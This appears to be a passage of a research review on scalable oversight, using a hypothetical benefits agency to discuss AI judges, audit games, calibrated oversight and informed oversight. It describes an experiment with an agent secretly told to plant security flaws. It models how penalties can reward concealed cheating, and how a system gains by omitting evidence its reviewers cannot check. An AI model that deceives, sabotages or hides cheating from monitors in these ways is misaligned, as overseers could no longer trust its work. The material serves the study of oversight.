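*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used AI models to judge medical text or advice. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. In one of the larger studies, 49 clinicians agreed with one another at a level of only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A jury of AI models agreed with the clinicians about as well, at 0.47. Li and colleagues point out that a judge and the system it evaluates may share the same gaps in knowledge, and that agreement figures cannot distinguish accurate judgement from shared ignorance. The jury's score therefore does not show that it was as good as a doctor.

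AI judges also do not always agree with experts on legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had AI models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal chamber for public contracts. AI judges' marks often differed from those of the official examiners, who failed every model on the written judgment. The models in the study are now old, so its results are better evidence of the need to check AI judges against examiners than of how current ones would do.

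Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still right only 80% of the time, so the agency gains no accuracy by paying for the two extra opinions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

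$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli's model predicted about 94% for independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as all nine together. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items.

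Human panels may do better, since Kohli reports 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the same items. But the system writes all the summaries that the benefits panel reads, and a summary that omits a specialist's letter misleads every doctor who relies on it. A unanimous vote by three doctors on such a summary could make the agency more confident than one doctor's vote would, while adding hardly any evidence.

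### How many expert verdicts are enough

An agency could use AI judges to save its expert panel time, and use the experts' verdicts to decide how much to trust each judge. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested whether it is better to keep only the most accurate judges or to use all of them and correct for their errors. On one benchmark, all 104 AI judges together reached a target level of quality for their probability estimates with 75 labelled examples, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300.

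Weak judges can help because a consistent error carries information. In a choice between two options, a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, once somebody knows to reverse the first judge's verdicts. Disagreement also shows which cases are hard.

This seems to conflict with Kohli's finding that extra judges add little, but Kohli looked mainly at whether the majority was right, while Li looked at whether the stated probabilities were reliable. Li too found that dropping weak judges helped before calibration. On another benchmark, the three best judges were right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the full panel of 38. The benchmarks also had known answers, which the benefits agency lacks.

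Simple corrections tend to work better when there are few labels. Seven judges who each answer yes or no can produce 128 combinations of answers. An agency with 200 expert verdicts would have fewer than two per combination on average, too few to learn a separate correction for each. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared tables that hold a correction for each combination with simpler methods that combine the judges' answers into a single score. The simpler methods had the lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The researchers suggest using a quarter of the labels to choose judges, half to fit the correction and a quarter to check the result, which would be 50, 100 and 50 of the panel's 200 monthly verdicts.

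Specialists may be worth calling only for some cases. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), by the same three researchers, used labelled examples to find which judges add information and which duplicate others. On a test of how well AI answers follow instructions, the method used about 3.5 judges per case and was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% when all seven were called every time. The agency might similarly send only psychiatric claims to a psychiatrist. None of these methods can correct labels that are consistently wrong in one direction, such as verdicts from doctors who saw only the summaries.

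### Calibrated Collective Oversight

The corrections described so far change an estimate or a stated confidence, but feedback can also control how cautiously a system acts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) proposes a method for this called Calibrated Collective Oversight. It combines several imperfect reviewers and adjusts their influence so that the average rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a chosen target.

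In the benefits case, the system might be able to grant a claim, deny it or refer it to a caseworker. Referral would be the baseline, a cautious action that the method assumes to be harmless. The system gives each action $a$ a score $U(a)$ for how much it favours that action. Several overseers, which could be smaller AI models or simple automatic checks, also score each action. A penalty $\Delta(a)$ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for referral. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

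$$U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. Suppose the system scores a denial at 0.9 and a referral at 0.4, and the denial has a penalty of 0.8. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the denial still scores higher, at 0.5 against 0.4. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.625, the system refers the claim instead. The overseers don't have to agree on the right action. But the penalty counts differences in both directions, so a denial that every overseer considered better than a referral would be penalised too.

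Nobody has to guess the right level of caution in advance. After each decision, the method observes a loss $\ell$, for example 1 for a wrong decision and 0 otherwise, and updates $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, a wrong decision raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a sound one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 sound decisions to offset one wrong one, which corresponds to one wrong decision in 20, or a 5% error rate.

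Overman and Bayati prove that after $T$ decisions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting level of caution and $\bar{\lambda}$ is a level at which the system always chooses the baseline. The proof works because $\lambda$ cannot climb far beyond $\bar{\lambda}$: at that point every claim goes to a caseworker, losses stop and $\lambda$ starts to fall. If $\bar{\lambda}$ is 1, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and the step is 0.1, the last term allows an extra 11 percentage points after 100 decisions and about one after 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary has chosen.

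The guarantee depends on some strong assumptions. The baseline must cause no loss, which is doubtful when a sick claimant waits months for a caseworker. At least one overseer must score each alternative differently from the baseline, or no amount of caution would rule that alternative out. And the method must receive the true loss after every decision. If the overseers barely distinguish harmful actions from safe ones, the guarantee still holds, but $\lambda$ has to rise further, and the system may refer many claims that it could have decided safely.

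In the main experiment, an AI agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix. A weaker model reviewed each fix ten times, seeing only four randomly chosen files from the project each time. The quickest fix was the baseline.

| Method | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
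| Always choose the quickest fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Collective oversight, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Collective oversight, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always choose the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but at the 5% target it kept only about a seventh of the thorough fixes' advantage in solving problems. It also adapted well when the share of sabotaged fixes jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. During that stretch, 6.1% of the fixes it chose had a flaw, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

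The researchers had planted the flaws themselves, so after every decision they could give the method feedback on whether it had chosen a bad fix. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings such feedback is rare or comes from another fallible judge. They show that random errors in the feedback matter less over time, but that errors that consistently lean one way can leave a lasting bias. If the benefits panel missed half of all wrong decisions because it read only summaries, the method could hold the recorded error rate at 5% while the true rate was about 10%. They also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since a single disaster hardly moves a long-run average.

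The panel also checks only 200 of the month's 10,000 decisions. The method could update $\lambda$ on those 200 alone, but its guarantee would then cover only those cases. With random selection, the guarantee should also roughly hold for the other 9,800, as long as the system cannot tell which files the panel will open.

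## How much review it takes to deter misleading judgements

If the system cannot tell which appeals the panel will check, checking 2% of them could deter misleading judgements in all of them. How well this works depends on what the system gains from a misleading judgement and what it loses when the panel finds one.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. If the offence brings in $Y$, the offender pays a fine $f$ with probability $p$, and $U$ measures how much a sum of money is worth to the offender, then the expected benefit is

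$$p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

An offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk considers only the average outcome, $Y - pf$. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves that average unchanged and saves money on police and courts. Becker finds that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to convict almost none of them and punish those few very heavily. People with experience of the courts tend to think that certainty deters more than severity. In Becker's model, that would mean that offenders like risk.

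Training that maximises average reward is roughly the risk-neutral case. In the earlier example, leaving out the specialist's letter raised the system's average reward by 0.15. Suppose the panel read the full file in 2% of cases and always spotted a missing letter. Any penalty above 7.5 would then outweigh the average gain from omission, because 2% of 7.5 is 0.15. But in its present hours the panel can read only six or seven full files a month, and at that rate the penalty would have to exceed about 225.

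### When the auditor reacts

Becker treats the chance of detection as fixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island. Unlike the weather, the police can respond to what people do, so they may well patrol less when drivers stop speeding.

Agarwal and colleagues build this reaction into a game between two AI models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver's answer is aligned with probability $p_{\text{align}}$ and otherwise misaligned, for example persuasive but wrong. The auditor checks the answer with probability $p_{\text{audit}}$. The other quantities are rewards and costs, shown here with values for a worked example.

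| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $r_A$ | Solver's reward when an audit finds the answer aligned, or when there is no audit | 1 |
| $r_M$ | Solver's reward when an audit finds the answer misaligned | −1 |
| $\Omega$ | Solver's extra gain from a misaligned answer, with or without an audit | 0.5 |
| $r_{\text{catch}}$ | Auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer | 1 |
| $r_{\text{fp}}$ | Auditor's cost for a false alarm, meaning an audit of an aligned answer | 0.6 |
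| $r_{\text{audit}}$ | Auditor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |

An aligned answer earns the solver $r_A$ whatever the auditor does. A misaligned one earns $\Omega$ on top, but an audit replaces $r_A$ with $r_M$. On average, an aligned answer is therefore better for the solver by

$$p_{\text{audit}}(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

An audit earns the auditor $r_{\text{catch}}$ if the answer is misaligned and costs it $r_{\text{fp}}$ if the answer is aligned, and it costs $r_{\text{audit}}$ either way. Its average value to the auditor is

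$$(1 - p_{\text{align}})\,r_{\text{catch}} - p_{\text{align}}\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}$$

In the example, the solver does better by being honest only if the auditor checks more than 25% of answers, and the auditor does better by checking only if fewer than half of the answers are aligned. The two can never settle on fixed choices. If every answer is aligned, the auditor does better by stopping. Once it stops, the solver does better by misleading, which makes audits worthwhile again, and frequent audits then lead the solver to return to honesty.

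The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomise, at rates that leave neither with a reason to change. Setting the two expressions to zero gives

$$p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M} = \frac{0.5}{2} = 25\% \qquad p_{\text{align}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}} = \frac{0.8}{1.6} = 50\%$$

Lowering $r_M$ from −1 to −3 makes the punishment harsher and halves the audit rate to 12.5%, but the share of aligned answers stays at 50%. Unaudited misaligned answers rise from 37.5% of all answers to about 44%, so the harsher punishment makes the outcome slightly worse.

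The penalty drops out because the solver's level of honesty must leave the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, and that level depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. Tsebelis describes how this might happen over time. A higher fine reduces speeding at first, the police notice and patrol less, and drivers gradually go back to speeding. Rewarding people for obeying the law has the same result in this model, so raising $r_A$ would not help either.

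Changing the auditor's payoffs does help. If an audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the share of aligned answers rises to 56%. If a false alarm lowers it by 0.2 instead of 0.6, the share rises to 67%. The benefits agency might therefore give doctors better tools for searching files and not treat a check that finds nothing as wasted time. The model may be too simple here, since Agarwal and colleagues cite later research in which rewarding inspectors shifted violation rates in unexpected directions.

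### Committing to an audit rate

Tsebelis (1990) argued that, under many conditions, penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium. Others have disputed this. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game with findings mostly from British research and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than crime prevention does. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders responded to it more than predicted.

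Much depends on whether the auditor can commit to not lowering the audit rate. If the agency fixes the rate at 26% by rule in the worked example, an aligned answer is always better for the solver by 0.02, and training should keep pushing towards honesty instead of stalling at 50%. With the harsher penalty, a fixed rate of 13% would be enough, so penalties work as Becker expected when the audit rate cannot fall in response.

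Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study committed audits of people who apply for benefits or credit. Someone who falsely makes a claim of type $k$ expects to receive

$$\text{pay}(k) - p_k\,\text{pen}(k)$$

where $\text{pay}(k)$ is the payment for that type of claim, $p_k$ is the share of such claims that the agency audits, and $\text{pen}(k)$ is the penalty for misreporting. A false claim worth \$1,000 with a penalty of \$4,000 brings in nothing on average if the agency audits a quarter of such claims. For a \$500 claim with the same penalty, an eighth is enough, so an agency can save audits by setting a separate rate for each type. Das and colleagues prove that when the agency commits in advance, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help it, even if applicants settle on the pattern of misreporting that is worst for the agency.

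The promise may be hard to keep, because an auditor who has deterred all misleading answers catches nobody. In the worked example, the auditor then loses 0.8 on each audit. A benefits agency whose panel had found no misleading summaries in two years would probably come under pressure to cut the panel's hours, even if the panel was the reason there were none. A legal duty to audit, such as the annual requirement in the Illinois law, is one way to make such cuts harder.

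An agency could also aim its penalties at the vendor. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator who sees only a sample of a system's results can keep out companies that break the rules without also driving away those that comply. They prove that this is possible only if a technical condition holds and every random mixture of rule-breaking systems also counts as breaking the rules. A simple checklist can fail the second condition. Suppose a vendor must reach 80% accuracy on back injuries and 80% on psychiatric claims. One model scores 95% and 70%, and another scores 70% and 95%. Neither complies, but a vendor that picks one at random for each claim averages 82.5% on both.

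### When reviewers make mistakes

So far an audit has always revealed the truth. Agarwal and colleagues extend the game to fallible reviewers, who condemn a share $\kappa_{\text{tp}}$ of misaligned answers and wrongly condemn a share $\kappa_{\text{fp}}$ of aligned ones. Leaving aside mistakes by the solver itself, the audit rate needed to deter it becomes

$$p_{\text{audit}} > \frac{\Omega}{(\kappa_{\text{tp}} - \kappa_{\text{fp}})(r_A - r_M)}$$

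If the panel condemns 60% of misleading judgements and 10% of sound ones, the review rate needed in the worked example doubles from 25% to 50%. If it condemns both equally often, no amount of review will deter misleading judgements.

A panel that reads only summaries may do worse than that. In the earlier example, it rejected denials more often when the summary mentioned the specialist's letter. Each extra review then increases the incentive to leave such evidence out of the summary. An agency in this position should improve what the panel sees before paying for more reviews.

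### Reviewing every flagged answer and some of the rest

Expert time is expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues propose that a cheap auditor should screen the answers and an expensive judge should review only some of them. The judge could be a person or a panel.

1. The solver submits an answer or abstains. Abstentions do not go to the judge.
2. The auditor flags the answer if it thinks the answer is wrong.
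3. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with a fixed probability $\rho$. The random draw comes after the answer and the flag, and neither model can see it.

The random share is a committed minimum of review that the auditor cannot reduce. If the auditor flagged nothing, through lack of effort or by design, random review would still reveal some of its misses, and the developer could penalise both models for them. Answers that the judge never sees have no verdict, so nobody should record them as correct.

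Estimating how often the system is wrong requires weighting the panel's verdicts. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of the month's 10,000 appeals. The panel reviews all of those and a random 100 of the other 9,900, and it overturns 60 flagged decisions and 5 unflagged ones. Without weighting, 65 errors in 200 reviews would give an error rate of 32.5%. But each reviewed unflagged case represents 99 unflagged cases, so the estimated total is $60 + 5 \times 99 = 555$ errors, or about 5.6%. This estimate could easily be 400 errors too high or too low, and a smaller random sample would make it less precise.

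Random review alone is a weak deterrent. If $\Omega$ is 0.5, the panel never errs and the auditor flags nothing, the panel sees about 1% of misleading answers, and the gap between $r_A$ and $r_M$ would have to exceed 50 to deter them. If the auditor instead flags half of the misleading answers, the panel sees just over half of them, and a gap of 1 is enough. The protocol therefore depends heavily on the auditor's skill, and it can backfire if the auditor flags sound answers more often than misleading ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that all these rates can drift as the models adapt, so a penalty that deters at the start of training may not deter later.

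### A coding experiment with changing rewards

The developer's best outcome in the game is aligned answers with no audits, but with fixed rewards both models drift away from it. Agarwal and colleagues reason that, because models change gradually in training, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near this outcome, even though it is not an equilibrium.

The researchers tested the idea on programming problems, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor read the program and wrote one test that should fail if the program had a bug, or abstained. They then ran the benchmark's own tests to check whether the program worked.

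In each of 80 training rounds, the controller picked one of eight sets of rewards. The solver then trained while the auditor stayed fixed, followed by the reverse. The researchers scored the result on a scale of their own: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for an error that the auditor caught, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error that nobody caught. The controller picked sets that had recently led to high scores more often, but it kept trying the others.

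One of the three baselines trained the solver alone for the same total number of steps. The other two trained both models with fixed rewards, using either a simple right-or-wrong scheme or the default reward set from which the controller's seven other sets were derived. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever the solver submitted a wrong program instead of abstaining.

| Training | Hallucinations on held-out problems |
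|---|---|
| Start of the adaptive run | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The result with changing rewards was 52% lower than the best baseline. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% for the right-or-wrong rewards.

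The rewards explain part of the difference. When the solver was trained alone, or with right-or-wrong rewards, it received zero for both abstaining and writing a wrong program, so guessing could never score worse than abstaining. The default rewards penalised errors that the auditor caught, but gave 0.1 for errors it missed, the same as for abstaining. Midway through that run, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time, so almost nothing was checked and the solver again had no reason to abstain.

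Agarwal and colleagues interpret this collapse as confirming the game's prediction that the auditor would lose its incentive to inspect as the solver improved. The auditor did fall silent, but that explanation seems incomplete. About 60% of the solver's programs for held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so the auditor had plenty to find. Under the default rewards, it lost 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for staying silent about a bug. Silence may have been the safest choice for an auditor that was not very good at writing tests.

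The solver trained with changing rewards also abstained much more often. On LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and scored lower on the researchers' own scale than the original model. One reason could be that the scale gives more credit for a wrong program that the auditor catches than for an abstention.

The solver did at least tend to abstain on problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed 86% of the held-out problems on which it would have abstained, compared with 58% of all held-out problems. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 99% and 85%.

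A solver can achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In another run, the researchers trained the solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for each abstention. It learned to abstain on 97.5% of the held-out problems, and its hallucination rate fell to 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of them. A benefits system that answered "the file does not settle this" for every claimant would also rarely mislead the panel, but it would not help decide any claims.

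Each method had only one main training run, so chance may account for some of the differences. The controller's final estimates for its eight sets of rewards were also close together, so they offer little guidance about which rewards to use elsewhere. And the experiment relied on tests that could check every program, while disability appeals have no equivalent tests.

### Improbable oversight

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a way to deter violations that reviewers can hardly ever detect. The penalty is inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If a violation gains 1 when nobody notices it and reviewers detect it 1% of the time, then with a penalty of $f$ the average result is

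$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times f$$

This is negative only if $f$ exceeds 99. The reviewer only needs a method with some chance of exposing the violation, such as checking an essay for plagiarism against a few random books from a large library. In the benefits case, a doctor who read ten random pages of a 600-page file would have a one in 60 chance of finding a one-page letter, so deterring a misleading judgement that gains 1 would take a penalty above 59. If the panel opens only one file in 50, the chance falls to one in 3,000 and the penalty has to exceed 2,999.

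Saunders assumes that the system correctly understands how its rewards work. But a system that learns only from the rewards it receives has to incur a penalty before the penalty can change its behaviour. If the system omits a letter 1,000 times in training and the panel detects one omission in 3,000, there is about a 72% chance that it is never penalised. With huge penalties, one false accusation by the panel could also outweigh the rewards for thousands of honest summaries.

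Saunders raises two objections to the basic scheme, both arising when the system is unsure whether it is committing a violation. First, the system may become far too cautious. A benefits system that faced a penalty of 2,999 for leaving out a letter might mention every page of the file, giving the panel a summary too long to use. Second, the system gains by making any violation harder to detect, because that lowers its expected penalty without making a violation less likely.

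Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of training. A monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with a lower probability $d_K$, and concealment costs the system $c$. If detected cheating forfeits its reward of 1 and also incurs a fine $\varphi$, concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

$$(1 + \varphi)(d_O - d_K) > c$$

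A larger fine can make concealed cheating more rewarding than open cheating. Suppose cheating earns 1 if undetected and nothing if detected, before any fine, and concealment reduces the payoff by 0.2 either way. The monitor detects 25% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Without a fine, open cheating earns 0.75 on average and concealed cheating 0.70. With a fine of 1, they earn 0.50 and 0.60. On a task that the system cannot solve honestly, where giving up earns nothing, any fine between 1/3 and 7 would select for concealment. A fine above 7 would deter both kinds of cheating. But if the monitor also flagged 5% of honest work, including giving up, the fine would have to exceed 14, and if it flagged 10%, no fine would be enough.

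The danger is greatest on tasks that the system cannot solve or is not confident of solving. Where it is confident, honest work can earn more reward than concealed cheating, and a penalty can then restore honest effort. Hochberg notes that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that preceded the attack on Hugging Face had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The incident suggests that impossible tasks encourage cheating, but it does not show that training had selected for concealment. In the benefits system, the nearest equivalent to an impossible task is a file that does not settle whether the claimant qualifies. Hochberg finds that two other remedies need not favour concealment: removing whatever causes cheating to be rewarded, and rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved.

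Saunders suggests basing the penalty on the chance of detecting the particular violation, so that making it harder to detect brings no advantage. The agency would then have to know that chance. Underestimating it still deters violations, though it causes some excess caution, but overestimating it can make the penalty far too low to deter them. Suppose an omission is worth 1 to the system, and the agency sets the penalty at 100 because it believes it detects 1% of omissions. If it actually detects 0.1%, each omission still gains the system about 0.9 on average.

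The panel cannot tell from its own findings how much it misses. The agency could find out by planting cases, for instance by removing the specialist's letter from some summaries before the doctors see them and counting how often they notice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Rahman showing that occasional planted violations can also keep a monitor honest. The count would cover only the kinds of omission the agency's staff thought to plant, and a system that has read every appeal for years may have found others.

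## Why a system that knows more than its reviewers gains by omission

To plant every kind of omission that the system might have found, the agency's staff would need to know what the system knows. In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, called the general form of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. System A produces an output $y$, reviewer B gives it a score $B(y)$, and training pushes A towards higher scores. B cares about the output's true value, $U(y)$, but nobody can observe that value directly, so the score has to stand in for it.

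*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki page by the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a condition under which this works: B's score must be an "efficient estimate" of the true value relative to A. Roughly, A must be unable to predict in which direction the score will be wrong. In symbols,

$$E_A[B(y) - U(y)] = 0$$

for every output $y$ that A could choose, where $E_A$ is the average given everything A knows. The output with the highest expected score is then also the one with the highest expected value.

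Scores that are right on average can still fail to meet this condition. Suppose two summaries are each worth 0.5, and B scores one at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. B's average score is correct, but training will push A towards the summary that B overrates. The benefits panel overrates summaries that leave out the specialist's letter, so training will push the system to leave the letter out even though it has read it.

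### When the reviewer is abler but less informed

Christiano's problem can arise even when B is cleverer than A. In his example, A has to produce an original piece of work. B may be the better writer and critic, but if A adapted its piece from an obscure book in a large library, B would have to search the whole library for a book that A has already found.

Taylor's example is a partial Sudoku. The system, A, solves a puzzle and gives the reviewer, B, only some of the squares, which are valuable if they belong to a complete solution. The puzzle has to be large and have many solutions, because B could solve an ordinary newspaper Sudoku and compare. B can find solutions to the larger puzzle, but most of them will differ from A's squares, and that doesn't show that A's squares are wrong. A knows that its squares are good because it worked out the rest of the grid.

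Disclosure would help A in the Sudoku case but hurt it in the plagiarism case. A can prove that its squares are good by handing over the full grid, which is quick to check, so B can refuse to give credit without it. In the plagiarism case, the source would prove the copying, and only a plagiarist has one to show. An honest writer has nothing to hand over, so B cannot distinguish them from a plagiarist who keeps quiet.

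Taylor describes a similar pair of cases using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If B wants strings that the function produced from inputs of a certain form, A could prove success by revealing the inputs. But if B wants strings that did not come from such inputs, an honest A has no comparable proof to offer. B could try to make A generate its strings by a provably random procedure, but Taylor doubts that this would work for very different problems.

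In a benefits appeal, a missing letter is enough to prove that a summary omitted evidence. If the summary leaves nothing out, the system has no such document to produce, and the panel can confirm this only by going through the file.

Taylor also considers letting B see A's thought processes. B could then use everything A knows, but only if it understood how A thinks. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate this problem with a drone that streams its camera and laser measurements to a person. The person has the same data as the drone but cannot interpret the cloud of laser points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the size and distance of the objects around it.

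### Paying for explanations

An obvious remedy is to pay the system for telling the reviewer what it knows. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding it for approval plus the informativeness of its explanation:

$$R = a + \lambda i$$

Here $a$ is the reviewer's approval of the work, $i$ is how much the reviewer learns about the work from the explanation, and $\lambda$ sets how much information counts relative to approval. The hope is that the system will do good work and volunteer anything relevant to the reviewer's evaluation.

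Suppose the system can either produce original work, which needs no explanation and which the reviewer likes fairly well, or adapt other people's work, which gives a more polished result. If it adapts other people's work, it can hide its sources or list them. Listing them tells the reviewer a lot but sharply lowers the reviewer's approval.

| Option | Approval | Information | Reward if λ = 0.2 | Reward if λ = 0.8 |
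|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Derivative work, sources hidden | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Derivative work, sources listed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Original work never scores highest: hiding the sources does when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and derivative work with its sources listed does when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Saunders describes both failures in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*: when a good explanation would lower the reviewer's evaluation, the system tends either to do things it can explain well but that are not necessarily good, or to do things that look good and withhold the explanation.

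The result depends partly on the numbers. If original work had an approval of 0.85, it would win at any $\lambda$ below 0.55, but it would also win with no bonus, and a large enough bonus would still displace it. A bonus for information can never help original work against hidden copying, because it adds nothing to the score of an output that needs no explanation or of one whose explanation the system has withheld.

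The agency might offer a further bonus for a statement that nothing is missing. A plagiarist who hides their sources can make that statement as easily as an honest writer, so both would collect the bonus. To reward only the honest writer, the reviewer would have to know that there were no sources, which is what the scheme was supposed to reveal. The order of the options could change if hiding reduced the average reward by more than 0.1, for example through the penalties scaled to the chance of detection that Saunders proposes, or if the reviewer scored the work and the explanation separately.

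A large $\lambda$ can still help in an individual case, because a panel that learns about the specialist's letter can grant the claim. But the system would earn 1.1 for a wrong denial with a full account of the evidence against it and only 0.7 for a sound denial with nothing to disclose, so the agency would be training it to make mistakes that it can then disclose.

### Asking the system what it left out

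The panel could instead ask the system whether a file contains evidence against its decision. Training would reward correct answers on files the doctors had read in full, and the panel would then rely on the system's answers for files nobody had time to read.

Friedl and colleagues study this approach, which they call eliciting latent knowledge: getting a system to report honestly on things its questioners cannot observe. They show that correct feedback can, in some circumstances, give a system an incentive to answer honestly during training. But a system could earn the same feedback by predicting what the reviewers would conclude and reporting that instead of what it believes. As long as the reviewers are always right, both methods produce the same answers.

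The two systems would behave differently once the panel went back to reading summaries. If asked about an appeal whose summary left out a letter, the honest system would mention the letter. The other would predict that the panel would find nothing wrong, and would say that the file contained no contrary evidence. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

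The theorem shows that training cannot be guaranteed to work, but it could still work most of the time. How often would depend on which habit a real system learns more readily, which the proof does not settle. The proof also leaves open methods that look inside the system. One recent attempt, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), trains a model to answer questions about itself in a separate observer role. The paper compares the observer with several alternatives, including a more capable outside model that reads the transcript. That comparison is a good test for informed oversight, because an observer that could not beat the outside model would probably be adding little information that only the model itself had.

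### How much the reviewer has to know

The most demanding remedy is a reviewer who knows everything the system knows. Shah and colleagues state that, to rule out misalignment, it would be enough for people to know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always to be correct in endorsing such outputs. They use "knew" broadly, for anything that someone could in principle detect in the system's internal activity. This includes a trained habit of omission but not a letter that the hospital never sent.

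Christiano later described a narrower requirement, under which the reviewer must know the facts the system knows but need not understand everything the system does. His example was linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing a model by hand, yet the regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. On this view, the benefits panel would have to know that the letter exists and, if the system has learned it, that claims with such letters usually turn out to be valid. The panel would not have to trace how the system reads a file.

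Christiano pointed out that a reviewer given the system's training data will not necessarily learn everything from it that the system did. For a large model, doing so may be very hard.

A simpler rule would be to approve only what the reviewer understands. Christiano objected that the system would have to forgo actions that are good for reasons the reviewer can't follow, and would lose out to systems without that restriction. He also doubted that the rule was clear, since any action has some consequences that nobody has understood. The objection seems weaker for disability appeals than for the very capable systems he had in mind. An agency can send a puzzling denial to a caseworker, and a claimant arguably deserves reasons that a doctor can follow. But the rule would not help with omission, because a doctor can fully understand a summary that leaves out the letter.

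In practice, Shah and colleagues have the more modest aim of informed oversight of one input and one output at a time. For the benefits panel, that would mean being fully informed about a single denial. Good oversight of that denial would not guarantee that the system behaves well on unfamiliar appeals. Shah and colleagues try to secure that by other means, such as training on a wider range of cases.

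Shah and colleagues leave some problems unsolved even in the single case. A judgement may rest on a statistical pattern too complex to explain to the panel in words. An explanation can be convincing but given in bad faith, and a long argument can contain a false step that even a rival AI system cannot find. Reviewers who have all the facts may still endorse the wrong output, for instance because they prefer longer answers or ones that agree with their own views. The system may also be unaware of a harm itself. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a new compound without realising that it will be destructive, an accident that reviewers would not prevent by knowing everything the system knew. They say they do not know whether informed oversight will be effective in practice.

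### What a panel can tell apart

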